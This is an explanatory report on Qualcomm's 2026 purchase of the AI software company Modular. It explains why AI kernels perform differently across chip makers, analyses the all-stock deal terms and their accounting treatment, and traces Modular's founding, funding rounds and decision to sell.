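# Qualcomm's 2026 acquisition of the AI software company Modular

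## Why does AI software written for one chip not run well on another?

In July 2026 the chip designer Qualcomm completed its purchase of Modular, whose software lets developers run an AI model on different makers' chips without rewriting the code for each. Qualcomm (2026) announced the completion on 29 July, five weeks after announcing the agreement, and said it would keep Modular's products: the programming language Mojo, the model-serving software MAX and a hosted service, Modular Cloud.

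AI models run on accelerators, chips built to do the models' arithmetic quickly. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), made mainly by Nvidia and AMD. Phones and laptops often contain a neural processing unit (NPU), and some large companies design custom chips for their own use, as Google does with its TPU. A model that runs fast on one of these chips may run at a fraction of the speed on another, or not at all, even if the second chip's specifications are just as good.

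### One request, from the application down to the chip

When someone types a question into a chatbot, a trained model is used to answer it. Engineers call this work inference, to distinguish it from training the model. The application, which is the part the person sees, collects the text, passes it on and displays the reply. Any software company can write one, and it rarely contains anything specific to an accelerator.

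The serving software, or inference engine, comes next and handles requests from many people at once. vLLM is a widely used open-source engine. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through it. The engine splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and puts the request in a queue. A scheduler picks the requests for the next step, the model runs once over them, and the engine chooses one new token for each request from the probabilities the model computed. The cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its length limit.

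Developers usually write an AI model as code for a framework, most often PyTorch, an open-source project that began at Meta. The code describes the model as a series of mathematical operations, such as multiplying two matrices, without specifying how any particular chip should perform them. The developer supplies this code along with the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

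A compiler turns the description into instructions for a particular chip. It also rearranges the work, for instance by fusing two operations so that the intermediate result doesn't have to go to main memory and back. For Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs, the default compiler behind PyTorch's torch.compile function builds on Triton, a tool from OpenAI. Custom chips need more work. According to *EdgeALM* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), open-source compiler frameworks can supply the general parts of a compiler, but someone must still write the back end that generates the chip's own instructions. The chipmaker usually does this.

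The accelerator executes a series of kernels, small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* explains that launching a kernel can start millions of threads, each running the same code on its own piece of the data. Chipmakers ship libraries of hand-tuned kernels, compilers generate others, and projects such as vLLM add their own for the operations that matter most. Below the kernels, a runtime library copies data to the chip and starts the kernels, and a driver controls the hardware. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* compares the driver to an operating system for the GPU. The chipmaker normally supplies both the runtime and the driver.

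On NPUs, the chipmaker supplies more of the software stack. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) examined several frameworks for running language models on phones. Three of them (GENIE, MNN and MLLM) run on the NPU through Qualcomm's own software and so use Qualcomm's kernels. A fourth, llama.cpp, has its own open-source kernels, which give its developers more control but require much more engineering.

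### What differs between chips

Whoever writes a kernel has to make decisions that depend on the hardware, including how the kernel uses threads. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction at the same time, while AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64. If the code contains a branch and only some threads in a group take it, the others wait, so a larger group wastes more processing time. *Bridging the Vendor Gap* (Osborne, Naumchyk and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a particle-physics library that was moved from Nvidia's GPUs to AMD's. One of the library's kernels collects values from scattered places in memory. The obvious version performed well on Nvidia's GPUs, but the same source code ran 5 to 10 times slower on AMD's. That figure is rough because the paper gives no side-by-side timings for the two makers' GPUs.

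Chips also differ in memory. Each processor inside a GPU has a small amount of very fast storage, and a good kernel cuts its matrices into tiles that just fit there. Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues (2025) compared Nvidia's B200 with AMD's MI355X in *HipKittens*, a study from Stanford, AMD and the University of California, San Diego. Nvidia's chip has 40% more fast shared memory per processor, while AMD's has twice as many registers, the fastest storage of all. Tiles that are too small force extra trips to slow memory, and tiles that are too big can stop the program from running. Nvidia warns that a kernel will not launch on its GPUs if it needs more registers than the processor has.

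Designs differ much more outside GPUs. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight accelerator platforms, including one from Cerebras that occupies an entire silicon wafer and one from Groq with no external memory. The number of accelerators needed to hold a single 70-billion-weight model ranged from 2 to 576, depending on the platform.

Modern accelerators also contain matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. The shape of these blocks varies between chips, and a kernel has to arrange its data to match. In *GPU Goldmines*, Sharma, Levine and colleagues (2026) used WebGPU, a standard that lets web pages use a GPU, and found 8×8 blocks on Apple's chips, 16×16 on AMD's, and 8×16 on Nvidia's and Intel's.

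Chips also differ in how they handle number formats. Developers shrink models by storing each weight in 8, 6 or 4 bits instead of 16, but whether that speeds up the arithmetic depends on the chip. According to specifications listed by Hu and colleagues, the MI355X handles 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones, at 10.1 quadrillion operations a second, while the B200 handles them only as fast as 8-bit ones, at 4.5 quadrillion. Support can be even more limited on NPUs, which programmers use through proprietary software such as Apple's Core ML, Qualcomm's QNN and Intel's OpenVINO. *TileFuse* (2026) reports that such software often supports only some ways of compressing a model, and that many of these packages lack native support for AWQ, a popular open-source format.

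Even a general strategy that works well on one chip may not work well on another. Fast kernels on Nvidia's recent GPUs assign some thread groups to fetch data while others compute, and the fetching groups give up registers to the computing ones. AMD's hardware divides registers evenly and permanently, so the fetching groups keep registers they barely use. In a large matrix multiplication on AMD's MI355X, Hu and colleagues' best kernel using the Nvidia strategy reached 1,278 trillion operations a second, while a version in which every group both fetched and computed reached 1,610 trillion. The second figure is slightly higher than the 1,570 trillion that Nvidia's own library reached on the B200, so AMD's hardware was not what held back the first kernel.

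AI software written for one chip can crash on another as well as run slowly. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) included tests on phone GPUs from Arm and Imagination Technologies. Several models ran on these GPUs at the start of a conversation, when no data from earlier tokens was stored, but crashed once data from 2,048 tokens was stored.

### Memory-bound and compute-bound work

How much a badly fitted kernel slows a program down depends on what limits the chip at that moment. For example, a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. The B200 can read 8 terabytes a second from its main memory and perform 2.2 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second.

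To produce one token for one user, the chip must read every weight once, which takes 2 milliseconds (16 GB ÷ 8 TB/s). Each weight needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip performs 16 billion operations, which take about 7 microseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Engineers call such work memory-bound, meaning that faster memory or smaller weights would speed it up, but faster arithmetic would not.

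Now give the same chip a prompt of 2,000 tokens to read. It can apply each weight to all 2,000 tokens after fetching it once, so the memory time stays at 2 milliseconds, while the arithmetic grows to 32 trillion operations and takes about 14.5 milliseconds. This work is compute-bound. The two times are equal at about 275 tokens per step. (The sums assume peak speeds, which real kernels do not reach, and leave out the stored results from earlier tokens, which the chip must also read.)

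A model reads the prompt in the prefill stage and produces the answer in the decode stage. Gordic explains that prefill is usually compute-bound and decode memory-bound. Serving many users together makes decode more compute-bound, because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch. AMD's MI355X has the same memory speed as the B200 and slightly faster 16-bit arithmetic, so in theory it would match the B200's time on the single token and finish the prompt in 12.8 milliseconds. Whether it does so in practice depends on the software.

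### Running elsewhere and running fast elsewhere

Hardware portability means that a program runs correctly on different makers' chips. Performance portability means that it also runs fast on each of them, which is much harder to achieve. Advertising for portable software tends not to distinguish between the two.

Sharma and colleagues measured the gap by testing a matrix-multiplication kernel on four GPUs, one each from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. They tried every valid combination of settings, such as tile size and threads per group, then ran each chip's best settings on the other three. The kernel worked on every chip, but on average it reached only 77% of the speed it had with the chip's own best settings. In the worst case, Apple's settings on the Nvidia card, it reached 40%. Matrix-vector multiplication, which dominates single-user decoding, kept 95% of its speed because it is memory-bound,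 and the settings matter little once the data arrives efficiently.

When the researchers picked, for each matrix size, the one setting that did best across all four chips, the average rose to 90%. These percentages compare WebGPU kernels only with other WebGPU kernels. WebGPU lacks some features that chip makers' own tools offer, so the gap from the fastest possible kernel on each chip is probably larger. Browser configuration also matters. On the same Nvidia card, settings tuned for one configuration kept just 70% of the best speed in another.

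Memory-bound work does not always run well on a different chip. The physics kernel that slowed by a factor of 5 to 10 was also memory-bound, probably because it reads from scattered memory locations, while a matrix-vector product reads memory in order. A single-user decode test is therefore a fairly easy test of portable software, and tests of prefill and large batches reveal more about the quality of the kernels.

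AI systems that write kernels have not closed the gap either, judging by *KernelGenBench* (2026). In one test, Claude Code, running Anthropic's since-superseded Opus 4.6 model, wrote kernels for 110 PyTorch operations on six hardware platforms. Between 83% and 96% of the kernels were correct, depending on the platform. But they ran at 0.86 times the speed of the benchmark's baseline on Nvidia and only 0.18 times on one platform, which the benchmark does not name. Writing kernels for the five other platforms also took 1.67 to 2 times as long as for Nvidia.

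Golden and colleagues found that compiling a model for some newer accelerators took up to 5,000 times as long as compiling it for a GPU, and they named programmability as a main bottleneck.

### What CUDA is, and why leaving it costs so much

CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform for its own GPUs. Released in 2007, it consists of extensions to languages such as C++, a compiler, a runtime, libraries of ready-made kernels, and tools for debugging and profiling. It also protects customers' code from changes in the hardware. According to Nvidia, machine code for one major generation of its GPUs will not load on the next, but a program can also include an intermediate form called PTX, which the driver translates for GPUs that did not exist when the program was built. Compatibility does not guarantee speed, and Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit Documentation* has separate guides to compatibility and tuning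 for its Turing generation of GPUs.

None of this works on other makers' chips. AMD offers a close counterpart to CUDA, called HIP. Translating source code from CUDA to HIP is easier than replacing the work that others have built around CUDA, which a company gives up by leaving. In the physics library that Osborne and colleagues converted, the kernels, automated tests and benchmarks had all been developed on CUDA. Some software higher in the stack also depends on CUDA. In the version that Gordic describes, vLLM by default prepares for work by recording sequences of GPU operations as "CUDA graphs". The support plans for Kimi-Audio, a speech model, exclude NPUs and platforms without CUDA, according to Yang and colleagues.

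Good kernels also take a long time to write, even for Nvidia's chips. Open-source kernels for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to earlier ones, took two years after the release of Nvidia's H100 GPU to reach peak speed on it. Hu and colleagues cite this delay to show how much effort kernels require, and they use the common phrase "CUDA moat" for the advantage Nvidia gets from its mature software. They write that a handful of experts produce the fastest AMD kernels in raw assembly code, a process too slow to cover the range of AI work.

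Programmers' experience also transfers imperfectly. Programmers trained on CUDA learn to fuse operations into one kernel, but Osborne and colleagues found that on AMD's GPUs, two simple kernels often run faster than one fused kernel, because the fused one needs too many registers. They report recovering the lost speed with a short list of such changes, without altering the commands that the library's users type. Hu and colleagues likewise kept a programming interface first designed for Nvidia's GPUs and rewrote the scheduling and memory handling beneath it. Both teams got good results, but they needed specialists who knew the new chip in detail.

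## What did Qualcomm agree to pay, and how did the deal close?

Modular, a company of about 150 people, sells software meant to spare its customers that kind of specialist work. On 24 June 2026, Qualcomm agreed to buy it for up to 19.2 million Qualcomm shares, worth $3.92 billion at the previous day's closing price. When the deal closed on 28 July, it was worth about $3.1 billion. Most of the difference comes from a fall in Qualcomm's share price, and there is no sign that the companies renegotiated.

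### From the first report to the closing

News of the talks came out late on Monday 22 June, US time (02:54 UTC on 23 June). Bloomberg Law's *Qualcomm Is Said to Near Deal for AI Software Firm Modular* (2026) cited unnamed people who put the value at about $4 billion and thought an announcement might come within weeks. The announcement came on Wednesday 24 June.

Qualcomm's (2026) press release did not include a price or number of shares, which is probably why some early stories described the terms as undisclosed. finanzen.at's *QUALCOMM Aktie* described them this way before the US market opened. CNA's *Qualcomm acquires AI startup Modular to diversify beyond smartphone chips* also called the sum undisclosed, but cited Bloomberg's figure of $4 billion as a guide.

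The number of shares became public the same day. Quartz (2026), citing the company, reported that Modular's owners would receive up to 19.2 million newly issued shares through a private placement. In a private placement, a company issues shares to a limited group without first registering the shares with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). US rules generally require a large listed company to report such an issue promptly if it is at least 1% of the company's stock. This one was about 1.8%, so the number probably came from a securities filing.

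Reuters calculated the $3.92 billion figure from Qualcomm's last closing price, according to its story *Qualcomm to buy startup Modular for $4 billion in AI software push* (Rooprai, 2026).

Qualcomm planned to complete the purchase between July and December 2026. Closing depended on the usual conditions and on "applicable regulatory approvals", but Qualcomm did not name any regulator. Its law firm, Paul, Weiss, mentioned only customary conditions, though it listed three antitrust partners on the team. In the United States, companies must normally notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department of a deal this large and then wait 30 days before closing. The deal closed 34 days after the announcement, just long enough for that wait if the companies filed within a few days of signing. An in-depth US investigation usually takes months, so it's unlikely that either agency opened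 one. It is unclear whether the deal also needed approval in other countries.

The deal closed on Tuesday 28 July, less than a month into the half-year that Qualcomm had indicated. Qualcomm announced the closing the next day and named Chris Lattner, Modular's co-founder and chief executive, its Executive Vice President of Advanced AI Software and Platforms. WIRED's *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion* had reported in June that Modular's entire staff was expected to move to Qualcomm and that the company would remain a standalone entity "for the foreseeable future", with headquarters in Los Altos, California.

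### What the shares were worth

In an all-stock deal, the buyer pays with its own shares, so the sellers become part-owners of the buyer. The contract can fix either the number of shares or their dollar value. If the buyer's share price falls, the sellers receive less value when the number is fixed, but the buyer has to hand over more shares when the value is fixed.

Qualcomm appears to have agreed to issue a fixed number of shares, or at least no more than a set maximum. It issued 18 million, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with the SEC after the deal closed. At the closing-day price, it would have needed nearly 23 million shares to deliver the original $3.92 billion.

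On the morning of the June announcement, finanzen.at listed Qualcomm's shares at $207.25 before the market opened, up 1.53% from Tuesday's close. That puts the close at $204.13. At that price, 19.2 million shares are worth $3.92 billion, which matches Reuters' figure.

For July, dividing $3.1 billion by 18 million shares gives about $172 a share. Both inputs are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from $165 to $180. The calculation may also slightly overstate the share value, because Qualcomm describes the payment as consisting "primarily" of shares, so a small part may have been something else.

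| | Announcement, 24 June | Closing, 28 July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares for Modular's owners | up to 19.2 million | 18 million | −6% |
| Price per Qualcomm share | $204.13 (close on 23 June) | about $172 | −16% |
| Value of the deal | $3.92 billion | about $3.1 billion | −21% |
| Qualcomm shares before the issue | 1,057 million (28 June) | 1,050 million (27 July) | −1% |
| Modular owners' stake after the issue | up to 1.8% | 1.7% | |

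The value fell by about $820 million. The lower share price accounts for 70% to 75% of the fall, and the rest is because Qualcomm issued 1.2 million fewer shares than the full 19.2 million. The split depends on the price used to value the missing shares. At the lower price of $172, they account for about $207 million of the fall and the price drop for $613 million, compared with $245 million and $574 million at the June price. Rounding in Qualcomm's figures could shift the split quite a lot, but the price drop accounts for more than half of the fall in every case.

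Because the deal was all stock, its dollar value depends on the date used to price the shares. Qualcomm's stock fell 8% on Tuesday, the day before the announcement. At Monday's implied closing price of about $222, the same 19.2 million shares would have been worth $4.26 billion.

The stake that Qualcomm's existing shareholders gave up changed much less than the deal's dollar value. It was going to be at most 1.8% of the company and ended up being 1.7%. As a rough guide to the effect on earnings per share, Qualcomm earned $1.87 per diluted share in the quarter that ended on 28 June. With 18 million more shares, it would have earned $1.84, before counting Modular's own revenue and costs.

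Qualcomm's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), puts the total at 1,070 million shares on 2 November, 20 million more than on the day before the closing. The Modular shares account for 18 million of the increase.

Qualcomm could have paid in cash instead of stock. At the end of June it held $8.3 billion in cash and marketable securities. It had also bought back 42 million of its own shares in nine months, for about $6.8 billion, and had authority to buy another $20.6 billion worth. A company that issues shares for an acquisition while buying others back is in effect paying partly in cash, but later and at the market price at that time. Buying back 18 million shares at the closing-day price would cost the same $3.1 billion. Unlike cash, stock makes Modular's owners gain or lose with Qualcomm for as long as they hold the shares.

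The recipients can now sell most of their Qualcomm shares. Holders normally can't resell privately placed shares on the open market right away, so acquirers often register the shares for resale afterwards. Newsquawk's *Qualcomm (QCOM) selling stockholders may resell up to 17.8mln shares* reports such a filing and calls it routine. The filing does not oblige anyone to sell, and executives' shares that still depend on continued service may carry separate restrictions.

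### What "up to" may have covered

Qualcomm issued 1.2 million fewer shares than the maximum, or 1.4 million fewer if the 17.8 million in the resale filing is the exact number issued. Qualcomm doesn't explain the difference in its press releases or its quarterly report.

Several ordinary explanations are possible. Merger contracts often adjust the price for the target's cash, debts and deal costs at closing. In a private placement, buyers also commonly pay cash to small shareholders who don't meet the wealth or income tests for receiving unregistered shares. That would be consistent with the word "primarily" in Qualcomm's description.

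Another possibility is that the missing 1.2 to 1.4 million shares were promised to Modular's staff. WIRED reported that the deal "includes $300 million for Modular employees", an average of about $2 million each for roughly 150 people, but did not specify whether they would be paid in cash or stock, or over what period. If Qualcomm promised stock awards that turn into shares only as people stay on, those shares might count towards the 19.2 million ceiling without having been issued by closing day. At the June price, the missing shares were worth between $245 million and $286 million, fairly close to $300 million. This is a guess from arithmetic, and the match may be a coincidence.

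### The executives' four-year shares

Of the 18 million shares issued, 4 million (about 22%) went to "certain executives" who must work for Qualcomm for four years after the acquisition. Qualcomm valued these shares at approximately $700 million and did not name the recipients. The award is too large to be the $300 million that WIRED reported for employees, since 4 million shares were worth about $800 million at the June price.

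Conditions like these are common when a buyer wants the people as much as the product. Someone who leaves early typically forfeits some or all of the shares.

They also make it harder to say what Qualcomm paid for Modular. US accounting rules require a buyer to separate what it pays for a business from what it pays people to work there afterwards. If an executive keeps shares only by staying, at least part of the shares' value is pay for future work, even though the executive received them in exchange for a stake in the old company. The part that reflects work done before the acquisition belongs to the purchase price. Qualcomm has said it will divide the $700 million between the two, but it did not give the proportions in its quarterly report.

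Qualcomm made such a division when it bought Alphawave, a designer of high-speed data connections, in December 2025. It gave some of Alphawave's executives securities worth $746 million that they can exchange for Qualcomm shares. Qualcomm counted $453 million, or 61%, as purchase price. The remaining $293 million depends on four years' service and counts as pay.

If Qualcomm divided Modular's $700 million in the same way, about $425 million would be purchase price and $275 million would be pay, or $69 million a year if spread evenly over four years. The accounting price of Modular would then be about $2.8 billion, not $3.1 billion. If the whole $700 million counted as pay, the price would be about $2.4 billion and the yearly expense would be $175 million. Qualcomm recorded $857 million of share-based pay in the June quarter alone, so even that expense would be noticeable but not large. The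 split depends on each executive's contract, so Modular's may be very different from Alphawave's.

The expense will be hard to spot from outside because Qualcomm reports share-based pay under unallocated items, not in its business segments' profits. The segment results will look the same whether the executives' shares count as part of the purchase price or as pay.

### How the purchase enters the accounts

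After an acquisition, the buyer has to divide the purchase price among the things it bought. It estimates the value of each identifiable asset, such as finished technology or customer contracts, and subtracts the debts it has taken on. It records any part of the price above that net value as goodwill.

Qualcomm had not yet allocated the purchase price for Modular when it filed its quarterly report. The accounts in that report run to 28 June, a month before the closing, and Qualcomm wrote that a preliminary allocation was "not practicable" in the time available. That is normal for a deal that closes just before a filing. Under accounting rules, a buyer has up to 12 months from the closing to settle the final values, in this case until 28 July 2027.

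The more of Modular's price that Qualcomm assigns to software rather than goodwill, the lower its reported profits will be over the next few years, although no extra cash leaves the company. This is because a company expenses acquired technology over the years it expects to use it, but takes a loss on goodwill only if the business turns out to be worth less than the accounts assume.

Qualcomm's other recent purchases suggest that goodwill will be the largest item. For Alphawave, which it bought for $2.27 billion, Qualcomm recorded $2.21 billion of goodwill, $239 million of finished technology and other intangible assets that it writes off over time, and $107 million of research still in progress. These amounts add up to more than the price because Qualcomm also took on $621 million of Alphawave's liabilities. For seven smaller businesses bought in the same nine months, goodwill made up about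 two-thirds of a combined $1.1 billion.

Qualcomm attributes most of the Alphawave goodwill to the "assembled workforce". Accounting rules do not let a buyer list a team of engineers as a separate asset, so the value of having the team already in place is counted as goodwill. Much of what Qualcomm wanted from Modular may be counted the same way. But Modular also has finished products, Mojo and MAX, and Qualcomm could reasonably assign them a larger share of the price than it assigned to Alphawave's technology.

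## How did Modular get from its founding to the sale?

Chris Lattner and Tim Davis started Modular in January 2022 after working together at Google. Both had spent years on the software between AI models and the chips that run them, and they thought the industry had built it badly.

### The founders and their earlier work

Lattner began LLVM, a collection of reusable parts for building compilers, as a graduate student at the University of Illinois in 2000. He joined Apple in 2005, where he led the work that put LLVM into Apple's own tools. In 2010 he began developing Swift, a programming language for writing apps, which Apple launched in 2014. The CV on his website, *Chris Lattner*, also lists five months in charge of Tesla's Autopilot software in 2017.

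From 2017 to 2020, he ran the Google team responsible for the compilers and runtimes beneath TensorFlow, the company's framework for building AI models. He also led the effort to get TensorFlow running on Google's TPU chips and to offer the chips to cloud customers. During those years he co-founded MLIR, a framework for building compilers. MLIR represents a program at several levels of detail, so that the makers of very different chips can share much of the compiler work. He then spent two years at SiFive, a processor designer, where he started a line of AI products.

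Davis came from the product side. GV's *Modular* (2022), a post by Google's venture capital arm, credits him with founding TensorFlow Lite, which runs models on phones and other small devices. GV also wrote that Davis and Lattner built MLIR together, though Lattner describes the original specification as joint work between six people.

### What they set out to fix

In Modular's founding post, published in April 2022, both men argued that TensorFlow, PyTorch and CUDA had grown into tangles of interdependent parts that outsiders could not easily extend to a new kind of chip (Modular, 2022). Each chipmaker therefore wrote its own software, and anyone deploying a model had to choose among dozens of toolchains with different limitations.

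Lattner and Davis compared this to the 1990s, when C and C++ programmers had to cope with dozens of proprietary compilers, each with its own extensions and gaps. GCC, a free compiler that worked on many processors, ended much of that fragmentation. LLVM later spread just as widely, though they admitted that its results on ordinary C and C++ code were only "on par" with those of existing compilers. They attributed its success to its structure as a set of libraries with defined interfaces. A database company, for example, could use LLVM's code generator to speed up queries without writing its own or understanding the rest of LLVM. They wanted to rebuild AI software in the same layered way, from the compiler up, so that it would work with any framework, in any cloud and on any hardware, without customers having to rewrite their code.

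The comparison makes the job look easier than it was, because a C program usually runs acceptably on any processor with a decent compiler, and an AI kernel does not. Lattner writes that the plan always assumed years of research before any payoff, and that he and Davis bet on inference becoming more important than training. He calls these ideas "heretical" for early 2022, before ChatGPT. The founding post supports him on the need for many kinds of hardware, and its complaints are mostly about deploying models, that is, inference.

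In *The Case for a Next-Generation AI Developer Platform*, Lattner, Davis and Johnson (2022) wrote that big technology companies had no business reason to build AI software for everyone else's chips and clouds. They called for "a neutral company" with no hardware, cloud or phones of its own to favour. This view came partly from experience, as the founders had tried and failed to get big companies to prioritise a general platform. According to Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers that interviewed Lattner in 2023, his job at Google had been to build the best compiler for TPUs, not the best compiler for AI, and Meta's PyTorch team worked mainly for Meta's recommendation and advertising systems.

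In another early post, Lattner and Davis wrote that many of their recruits had worked on AI infrastructure for years but had been held back by politics or indecision at their previous employers.

### Three funding rounds

Modular raised $380 million in all.

| Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | $30 million | GV | not published |
| 24 August 2023 | $100 million | General Catalyst | about $600 million |
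| 24 September 2025 | $250 million | US Innovative Technology fund | $1.6 billion |

Greylock, Factory and SV Angel also invested in the first round. All of them returned for the second, according to Modular's *We've raised $100M to fix AI infrastructure for the world's developers* (2023). The $600 million valuation comes from *Modular*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. It matches the figure in the headline of Clark and Holmes's report on the talks in The Information, *Modular, AI Startup Challenging Nvidia, Discusses Funding at $600 Million Valuation*.

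Modular (2025) announced a valuation of $1.6 billion for the last round, "almost tripling" the previous one. ABI Research, a technology analyst firm, gives $1.9 billion without a source. The two figures probably describe the same deal. Investors can quote a start-up's value before the new money goes in (pre-money) or after it (post-money). ABI may have treated the $1.6 billion as pre-money, since adding the $250 million gives $1.85 billion, which rounds to its figure.

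Sacra describes the $1.6 billion valuation as post-money, meaning that it includes the new investment. That is more likely, because companies usually announce post-money valuations, but Modular did not specify. The "almost tripling" fits either reading, because the increase is about 2.7 times whether both valuations are pre-money or both are post-money. The round's investors bought 15.6% of the company if the $1.6 billion is post-money, or 13.5% if it is pre-money.

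### From a CPU engine to a cloud service

Modular's first product, released in 2023, was an inference engine for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer. Latent Space reported that the engine ran models from existing frameworks 10% to 650% faster, and that GPU support would follow in the autumn. Modular also released the first version of Mojo that year (Tsai, *Mojo 1.0*, 2026).

ChatGPT had appeared near the end of Modular's first year, and companies now wanted to run large language models. These needed GPUs or other accelerators, so a faster CPU engine was of limited use. When Lattner returned to the Latent Space podcast in June 2025 for *The Shape of Compute*, the subject was matching Nvidia's performance with AMD's GPUs.

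That September, Modular described its product as a replacement for the chipmakers' own runtimes, CUDA and AMD's ROCm. Besides Mojo and MAX, the product included Mammoth, which spread work across large groups of machines. Modular called it "a hypervisor for AI", after the software that lets many operating systems share one server. One of its new investors, Sam Fort of DFJ Growth, made the same comparison, telling Reuters that Modular was "VMware for the AI era".

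Modular opened the source code of Mojo's standard library in 2024 and of MAX's kernels in 2025, according to its *ModCon 2026* (2026), a summary of its August conference. It kept the Mojo compiler closed until after the sale. But in February 2026, before the deal, Modular told users on its forum that it intended to make all of Mojo open source by the end of the year.

MAX's licence restricted which devices customers could run the software on, and Modular removed those limits only after the sale. In the forum thread *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?*, one user mentioned "non-Nvidia tier licensing" and thought it would look odd once the software ran on Qualcomm's chips. If that description is right, Modular was probably giving MAX away where it had to compete with Nvidia's mature tools and charging where customers had fewer alternatives. This is an inference, though the strategy would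 make commercial sense.

Hu reported for Reuters in September 2025 that Modular planned to charge businesses according to how much they used its software and to share revenue with cloud providers that offered it. The company called its position between the chipmakers a "Switzerland" strategy. Lattner told Reuters that Modular wanted not to crush Nvidia but to create "a level playing field so that other people can compete". The company also planned to use the new funding to expand into AI training.

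Charging by usage is easier for a company that runs the service itself. On 10 February 2026 Modular bought BentoML, whose open-source software packages AI models and deploys them on cloud servers. The two companies had already worked together on customer deployments for months. Lattner, Yang and Davis (2026) announced the purchase in *BentoML Joins Modular* without giving a price. They wrote that more than 10,000 organisations used BentoML, including over 50 of the Fortune 500, and promised to keep the software open source.

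MAX could make a model run fast on a given chip, but a business also needs software to start and stop servers, connect to its private network and keep everything running. Modular lacked that software, and BentoML supplied it. BentoML already sold a hosted service, BentoCloud, and Modular told forum users that it would base Modular Cloud on BentoCloud's infrastructure. By 11 June, Modular was offering the M3 model from the Chinese AI company MiniMax on Modular Cloud, two weeks before the sale and two months before the service opened to everyone.

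This put Modular in competition with more of the industry. ABI lists Fireworks AI, Baseten and Modal among Modular's rivals in hosted inference. Modular was also selling its own cloud service while counting on revenue from other cloud providers.

### Customers, staff and money

Modular's September 2025 announcement named many organisations as "co-architects", a term that doesn't show who was paying whom. The list included two AI businesses (Inworld and SF Compute), the trading firm Jane Street, four cloud providers (Oracle, Amazon's AWS, Lambda and TensorWave) and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia. After the sale was announced, GV's *Modular and Qualcomm* described Modular's users as hedge funds, hyperscalers and chip companies. This is consistent with the list, though GV had an obvious interest in making the users sound impressive.

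In May 2026 Modular partnered with Hippocratic AI, which makes voice software for conversations with patients. When it announced the partnership, Modular said that Hippocratic's systems ran on several inference engines, including vLLM and SGLang, so Hippocratic evidently had alternatives. Hippocratic's co-founder was due to speak at Modular's August conference, along with executives from Oracle and MiniMax.

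The usage figures are hard to interpret. In September 2025 Modular reported tens of thousands of downloads a month, growing by 75% a month. At that rate downloads would multiply more than 800-fold in a year, so the growth can only have lasted a short time. The company also claimed "trillions of tokens served daily". Eleven months later it reported billions of tokens a minute, which is also trillions a day. Traffic may have grown several times over, but the figures are too vague to tell. BentoML's 10,000 organisations don't amount to 10,000 customers, since anyone can use the open-source version for free.

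Modular had more than 130 employees in September 2025. WIRED reported around 150 in June 2026, while Lattner's CV gives "almost 200". BentoML's staff or hiring over the summer might explain the difference, or Lattner may have counted contractors.

Modular never published its revenue. Lattner mentions "many paying customers" and "the basis for a thriving commercial business", though the second phrase suggests the business was still fairly small. He says the company had nearly $150 million in the bank when Qualcomm acquired it. Modular had raised $380 million, so it had spent at least $230 million more than it earned over four and a half years.

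Modular spent much of that money near the end. Even if it had used up its first $130 million by September 2025, it spent another $100 million, net of revenue, in the next ten months. That is at least $10 million a month, compared with at most $3 million a month before. This estimate assumes that the whole $250 million went to the company, as Sacra describes, and none to shareholders selling their shares. Some of the $100 million may have paid for BentoML, and a cloud service also needs expensive computing capacity.

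### Why sell after nine months?

Until June 2026, Modular appeared to be planning to stay independent. In March, Heath (2026) interviewed Lattner at Nvidia's conference for *Trying to break Nvidia's lock-in* and introduced him as the person most determined to challenge Nvidia's dominance. In April, Modular opened offices in Edinburgh and San Francisco. On 17 June, it began selling tickets for its August conference. *ModCon 2026* (Modular, 2026), the notice for the event, promised support for new hardware and did not mention a buyer. News of the talks with Qualcomm came out five days later.

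Lattner says Modular joined Qualcomm to move faster. In the announcement with Qualcomm, he said the deal would bring "the scale and platform reach to accelerate that mission", and he made the same point in a post quoted in *Qualcomm Acquiring Modular* (Tsai, 2026). His CV, updated in September, adds that Qualcomm shared Modular's vision, and that together they could spread the technology much faster than a start-up could and help new kinds of chips get adopted. He doesn't discuss the price or whether Modular had other offers.

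The explanation is plausible up to a point. A start-up has to persuade people to install its software, whereas Qualcomm can supply it with its chips. Lattner had also seen this work at Apple, where LLVM matured with years of company funding and Swift began. Both are open source, and many companies besides Apple use LLVM. But the explanation is hard to reconcile with the founders' argument in 2022 that the job needed a company without hardware of its own. WIRED concluded that "the structure of Qualcomm won out", recalling that Lattner had called the problem "structural" and said it had to be solved outside Big Tech.

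Price is an obvious alternative explanation for the sale, although nobody involved has given it. Babu, reporting the talks for Reuters, called the expected $4 billion "a significant step-up" from the September valuation of $1.6 billion. The agreed price was about 2.4 times that valuation, and the deal was still worth about 1.9 times the valuation after Qualcomm's shares fell. Part of the deal was meant to keep employees and executives, so not all of the gain went to investors. It was still a large return in under a year, paid in shares that, unlike Modular's, trade on a stock market.

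Modular had enough money to keep operating without a sale. Lattner writes that it had "extensive runway", and its bank balance is consistent with that. At $10 million a month, $150 million would have lasted about 15 months, until late 2027, or longer if the BentoML purchase accounts for much of the earlier spending. But investors like to see results well before the money runs out. Modular would probably have needed to raise another round in 2027, or earn a lot more from customers, while paying for a cloud service and trying to enter the training market. If so, its choice in June 2026 was between a firm offer and a future round at an unknown price. This is an inference from the cash figures, and Modular's board may have seen it differently.

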